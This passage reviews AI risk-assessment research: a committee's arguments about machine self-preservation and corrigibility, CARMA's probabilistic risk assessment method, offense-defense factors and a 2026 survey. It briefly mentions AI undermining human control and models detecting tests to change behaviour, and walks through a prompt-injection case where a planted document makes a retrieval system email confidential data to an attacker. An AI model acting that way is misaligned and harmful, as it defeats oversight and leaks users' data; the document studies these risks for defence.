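Yann LeCun, who spoke at the Asilomar conference, has argued that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves or dominate others unless people build one in. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings human instincts, but a weaker one to the committee's argument that machines would protect themselves as a means to some other goal. Casper and Mindermann report that AI behaviour that undermines human control has become a major challenge for safety testing. This is some evidence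 for the committee's argument, but it doesn't settle the cause, since models might also pick up such behaviour from the human writing they are trained on.

The committee also argued that developers should think about safety early because it may be difficult to add later. Its example was the C programming language, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. This saved memory but left programs open to buffer overflows, in which data spills past the space reserved for it. Attackers were still exploiting these overflows decades later. The committee expected AI systems built mostly by trial and error to be similarly hard to fix, and compared them to brains, which did not evolve to be easy to understand.

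This advice is hard to follow mainly because developers may not have a safer method that works as well. Today's leading systems come largely from the kind of automated search that the committee worried about. Many researchers have responded by building safeguards that should work even if a model is untrustworthy. The committee also recommended safeguards, but only as a backup, whereas Tegmark and colleagues made control one of three main areas in a layered defence. A layered defence seems more realistic while nobody can show that a powerful model is safe by design.

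For the committee, a good outcome meant prosperity on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, shared by all of humanity. It adopted Bostrom's principle that people should develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. It also wanted designs that would turn out well whatever the moral character of the team in charge. That last goal is hard to combine with corrigibility, because if operators can change a system, bad operators can too. Review boards could reduce the problem by watching the operators, but the committee didn't resolve it in the chapter.

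Besides review boards, the committee wanted researchers to share safety work openly and to be able to raise concerns about their own laboratories without retaliation. It was more cautious about publishing other AI research, where the benefits of openness have to be weighed against the risks. The economics committee warned in the same draft that any AI policy might slow innovation, but that objection has limited force against measures that organisations could adopt voluntarily and at modest cost.

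A more serious objection is that voluntary measures are too weak. Casper and Mindermann wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt good practices. A review board that a company appoints and can dismiss provides little incentive or accountability.

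## CARMA and risk assessment for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, Mallah has worked at CARMA on how to measure the danger posed by AI systems, which is necessary for holding developers to a safety limit.

CARMA's exact founding date is unclear, but it was recruiting through a Future of Life job board by 28 April 2024. It advertised two posts under the title *AI Risk Management Researcher*, at $150,000 to $180,000 a year. One researcher would study the balance between harmful and protective uses of AI, and the other would develop ways to quantify the risks of AI systems more broadly. Both lines of work led to papers within about a year.

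CARMA is legally a project of Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a California charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor, so it is separate from FLI. The two still have close ties. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists a general support grant to CARMA, and Aguirre, FLI's executive director, is one of CARMA's advisers. Mallah may also still hold his part-time post at FLI, but the latest evidence is from April 2025.

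CARMA's team page, which carries a 2024 copyright notice, lists twelve people, including Mallah. Several also had jobs elsewhere. Kyle Kilian, who leads work on public security, spent more than a decade in defence and intelligence, and Joe Rogero was a reliability engineer. Mallah had worked in financial risk and, according to his biography on the page, co-led a centre on AI auditing at the consultancy Keystone Strategy.

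CARMA has five programs. The first develops methods for assessing AI systems, and the second studies threats to public security and how to prepare for them. The others cover conflict and cooperation between states, the offense-defense balance, and technical ways to control powerful AI agents that are hard to align.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts a method used in nuclear power and aerospace. Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who leads the project at CARMA, is the first of the paper's four authors, and Mallah is the last. The best evidence of his own contribution is that the paper cites two papers then in preparation, both with Mallah as first author, as the sources of its taxonomy of hazards and its concept of a "societal threat landscape".

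Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the likelihood and severity of harmful chains of events. At a nuclear plant, engineers start with an event such as a pump failure and trace the failures that could follow and lead to core damage. They combine the parts' failure rates to estimate how likely each chain is, and can then add protection where it would help most.

This works because a power plant has parts with known failure rates. A neural network doesn't divide neatly into such parts, and it may meet its objective in ways its designers never considered. There is also little history for calculating frequencies, and the harm can spread well beyond the system, for example when AI-generated misinformation erodes trust in institutions. Wisakanto and colleagues compared the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

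They also criticized six existing ways of assessing AI. Benchmarks, model evaluations, red teaming and audits can show that a system has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. A red team, which attacks a system to find its flaws, may fail only because it didn't try the right approach. Capable models may also detect that they are being tested and change their behavior. Safety benchmark scores often rise with general capability, so a better score may not mean a safer system. Evaluations usually cover only harms testers chose in advance. Auditors within a company lack independence, and outside auditors lack access.

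Company scaling policies set out which safeguards a developer will adopt as its models become more capable. Wisakanto and colleagues objected that these policies use a few coarse risk categories, neglect wider effects on society, treat further scaling as the default and typically rely on internal evaluation. They thought safety cases were more rigorous. These are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but assessors may define that use too narrowly, and a single false claim can undermine the whole argument.

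Most of these criticisms are reasonable, but some also apply to PRA. It can't prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability either, and it takes much of its evidence from red teams, benchmarks and safety cases, so it can miss the same risks they miss. In their own grading of the methods on nine criteria, Wisakanto and colleagues gave PRA the top grade on seven, more than any other method. They gave it the lowest grade for enforcing objectivity, and they recommended using it alongside the other methods.

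### How an assessment works

CARMA turned the method into a spreadsheet workbook, which it first released on 21 October 2024, according to PRA for AI, the project's website. Assessors begin by choosing one of eleven protocols, which range from a quick scan to a detailed study of how risks interact and spread.

They then work through a taxonomy with four categories of system aspect:

- **capabilities**, or what the system can do, such as planning;
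- **domain knowledge**, such as expertise in biology or cybersecurity;
- **affordances**, or the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act;
- **impact domains**, or the people, institutions and parts of the biosphere that it could harm.

The taxonomy has five levels: categories, groups, aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. It contains ten groups and about 60 aspects. The lowest levels contain only examples, so assessors have to add hazards relevant to the system they are assessing, drawing on incident databases and experts. Like Mallah's 2017 research map, the taxonomy is a tree that helps people notice what they might otherwise miss, but only the taxonomy leads to a ranking.

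In **bottleneck analysis**, assessors imagine each aspect in turn reaching its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what new harms become possible. They also distinguish hazards of **competence**, in which a system succeeds at something harmful, from hazards of **incompetence**, in which it fails at something useful. In the more thorough protocols, they also check pairs of aspects, because two abilities that look harmless separately may be dangerous together.

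Assessors next trace a pathway from an aspect of the system to a harm, working either forwards from the aspect or backwards from the harm. They also consider "propagation operators", which are ways for a risk to grow or spread. One is correlation, in which many copies of a system make the same mistake.

Assessors then place each outcome in a severity band. The bands cover several kinds of harm, including these:

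| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1+ | $10 million+ | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20+ | $200 million+ | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700+ | $7 billion+ | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | A third world war |

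The bands widen quickly because harms from AI can cascade through society. The first ends at 21 deaths, rounded to 20. Wisakanto and colleagues got each later limit by multiplying the previous one by the next Fibonacci number: 34, 55, 89 and then 144.

Likelihood has nine levels. Level 8 covers chances of 1 in 10 or higher, and each level below it, down to level 1, covers chances ten times smaller. Level 0 is for events that are practically impossible. A fixed table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

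### One hazard from start to finish

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrated a pathway with an AI system that consults stored outside documents when it answers questions. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The following assessment uses their pathway and scales, but the probabilities and damage figures are invented for illustration.

1. **Aspect.** The assessors select "autonomous data management", which belongs to the agency group of capabilities.
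2. **Bottleneck.** They imagine the system becoming as good as it plausibly could at gathering and storing documents by itself. It would take in far more material that no person had checked.
3. **Competence and incompetence.** The system is competent at finding documents and carrying out instructions, but incompetent at recognising which instructions to ignore. The hazard comes from the combination.
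4. **Interaction.** The system can also send email, which is an affordance. Without some such way of sending data out, the attack would do much less harm.
5. **Pathway.** The system stores the poisoned document, retrieves it during a routine query and forwards confidential data to the attacker. The harm falls within individuals' privacy and security, an impact domain.
6. **Severity.** The assessors expect about $30 million in damage, which is severity level 1.
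7. **Likelihood.** For the coming year, they put the chance that someone plants such a document at 20%. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that the system stores it, then a 10% chance that it retrieves and obeys it, and then a 5% chance that the leak does this much damage. The 10% comes partly from a red team's results. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. This is likelihood level 5, and the risk level is 2.

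The assessors then apply the correlation operator. If thousands of companies use the same system and it takes in the same document at each one, the damage might reach $10 billion, or severity level 3. They put the odds at 1 in 50,000, or likelihood level 4, which gives a risk level of 3. The larger attack gets a higher risk level than the smaller one, even though it is 25 times less likely.

The report card shows the highest risk level in each group, so agency would score at least 3. The workbook also counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and logs the assumptions and evidence behind every estimate. Assessors can also sort the scenarios into broader dangers to society, such as infrastructure failure or governance breakdown.

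### How reliable are the estimates?

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over depth because they thought asking the right question mattered more than the quality of the answer. This makes sense for finding hazards that other methods overlook, but less so for deciding whether to release a system, which may depend on a few severe hazards that need detailed study.

The more basic objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Breaking a scenario into steps makes each judgement easier, but the errors multiply. In the example above, the true odds would be 1 in 125 if all four estimates were half the true values, and about 1 in 32,000 if they were double, so the risk level could be anywhere from 1 to 3.

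Wisakanto and colleagues accepted much of this, acknowledging that people struggle to tell very low probabilities apart, that examples can anchor assessors' judgement, and that different teams may not reproduce each other's results. They replied that an estimate within a factor of ten is often enough, especially for a catastrophe so large that even a small chance of it matters. Recorded assumptions are also easier to challenge than unexplained intuitions. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because for some hazards the first evidence might be a disaster.

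The risk table partly supports the argument for coarse estimates. A scenario that would kill more than 500 million people gets a risk level between 6 and 9 at any odds higher than 1 in 100 million, so even a large error in likelihood changes the result fairly little. But the risk level drops to 0 at likelihood level 0, which begins at 1 in a trillion, and no band covers odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. Two assessors who disagree about whether a catastrophe is extremely unlikely or practically impossible could therefore give it risk levels of 6 and 0.

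Some of the reference points are also wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues gave rolling a double six three times in a row as an example of likelihood level 6, but the odds are about 1 in 47,000, which is level 4. They also swapped two poker hands between likelihood bands. The $40 billion threshold for severity level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since the levels on either side equate to $10 million per death. These mistakes are easy to fix, but they could mislead assessors, who use such examples to calibrate their judgement.

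When members of a team disagree, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, a procedure adapted from the Delphi technique for consulting experts. They then use the highest estimate that still seems justified. This guards against complacency but raises scores. More thorough teams also tend to find worse scenarios, so comparisons between systems are fair only if the assessors put in similar effort.

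The best way to settle how much these problems matter would be to have several teams assess the same system separately and compare results. The paper doesn't report such a test or a completed assessment of a real system. Experts in high-risk industries and risk assessment reviewed the method and liked how it broke down scenarios and recorded uncertainty, but they wanted assessors to do calibration exercises first. The paper mentions plans to publish case studies and suggests testing forecasts against past events. Until someone does this work, the method is more convincing as a way to find and discuss hazards than as a way to measure them.

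### The balance between offense and defense

PRA concentrates on what could go wrong, but an AI system that can cause harm can also protect people. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) sets out six factors that influence whether harmful or protective uses spread more easily. Mallah is again the last author.

They applied the factors to AI-generated disinformation. A model with deep medical knowledge, for example, has the **raw capability** to write false health advice that could fool even professionals, but also to detect subtle errors in other people's claims. **Accessibility** determines who can use it for either purpose. If the model is **adaptable**, attackers can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and defenders can retrain it to recognise new tactics.

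The **release method** matters because a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can no longer monitor how people use it. **Safeguards** include filters and checks for suspicious activity, such as one account producing an unusual amount of content. The last factor is the **sociotechnical context**. False stories can do more damage during an election in an unstable country, and rules on labelling AI-generated content may help readers judge what they see.

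The factors also affect each other. Even strong safeguards achieve little if anyone can remove them, and strict access controls can limit the harm from a very capable model. Corsi and colleagues gave the example of GPT-J, a small open model that someone turned into WormGPT, a tool for cybercriminals.

They thought that attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, cites their paper in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), but found no single answer to which side AI would help in cybersecurity. He collected nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders. For example, attackers need only one success, but defenders design the networks and can watch what happens on them.

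The two papers are compatible, since Corsi and colleagues also expected the balance to differ between fields. But they didn't measure or weight their six factors, so a policymaker can't use the factors to calculate whether a particular release would do more harm than good. They left the measurements and network models of how the factors interact to future work.

### Open problems in 2026

Mallah also co-authored a much larger survey, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026), with contributors from more than a dozen organisations. The survey covers unsolved problems at each stage of managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Listed authors did not necessarily endorse every point.

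They sorted the problems into three types: those with no scientific consensus on what to do, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people broadly agree on the right approach but organisations don't carry it out properly. The distinction is useful because more research won't help much if a company is ignoring what researchers already know.

Risk management normally starts from a product's intended use, but people can use a general-purpose model in many ways its developer never planned. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse were still immature and that most organisations did not systematically list misuse scenarios. CARMA's taxonomy could help them do this. Ziosi and colleagues also cited the PRA paper as one of the few attempts to apply established methods to advanced AI, but this is not independent support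 because Mallah was involved in both papers.

An assessment might give a system a risk level of 6, but someone still has to decide whether 6 is too high. Wisakanto and colleagues suggested that regulators could use these risk levels to set limits. Such limits would be hard to enforce while nobody knows how closely different teams' scores agree, because a developer could dispute a failing score or look for assessors who would give a lower one.
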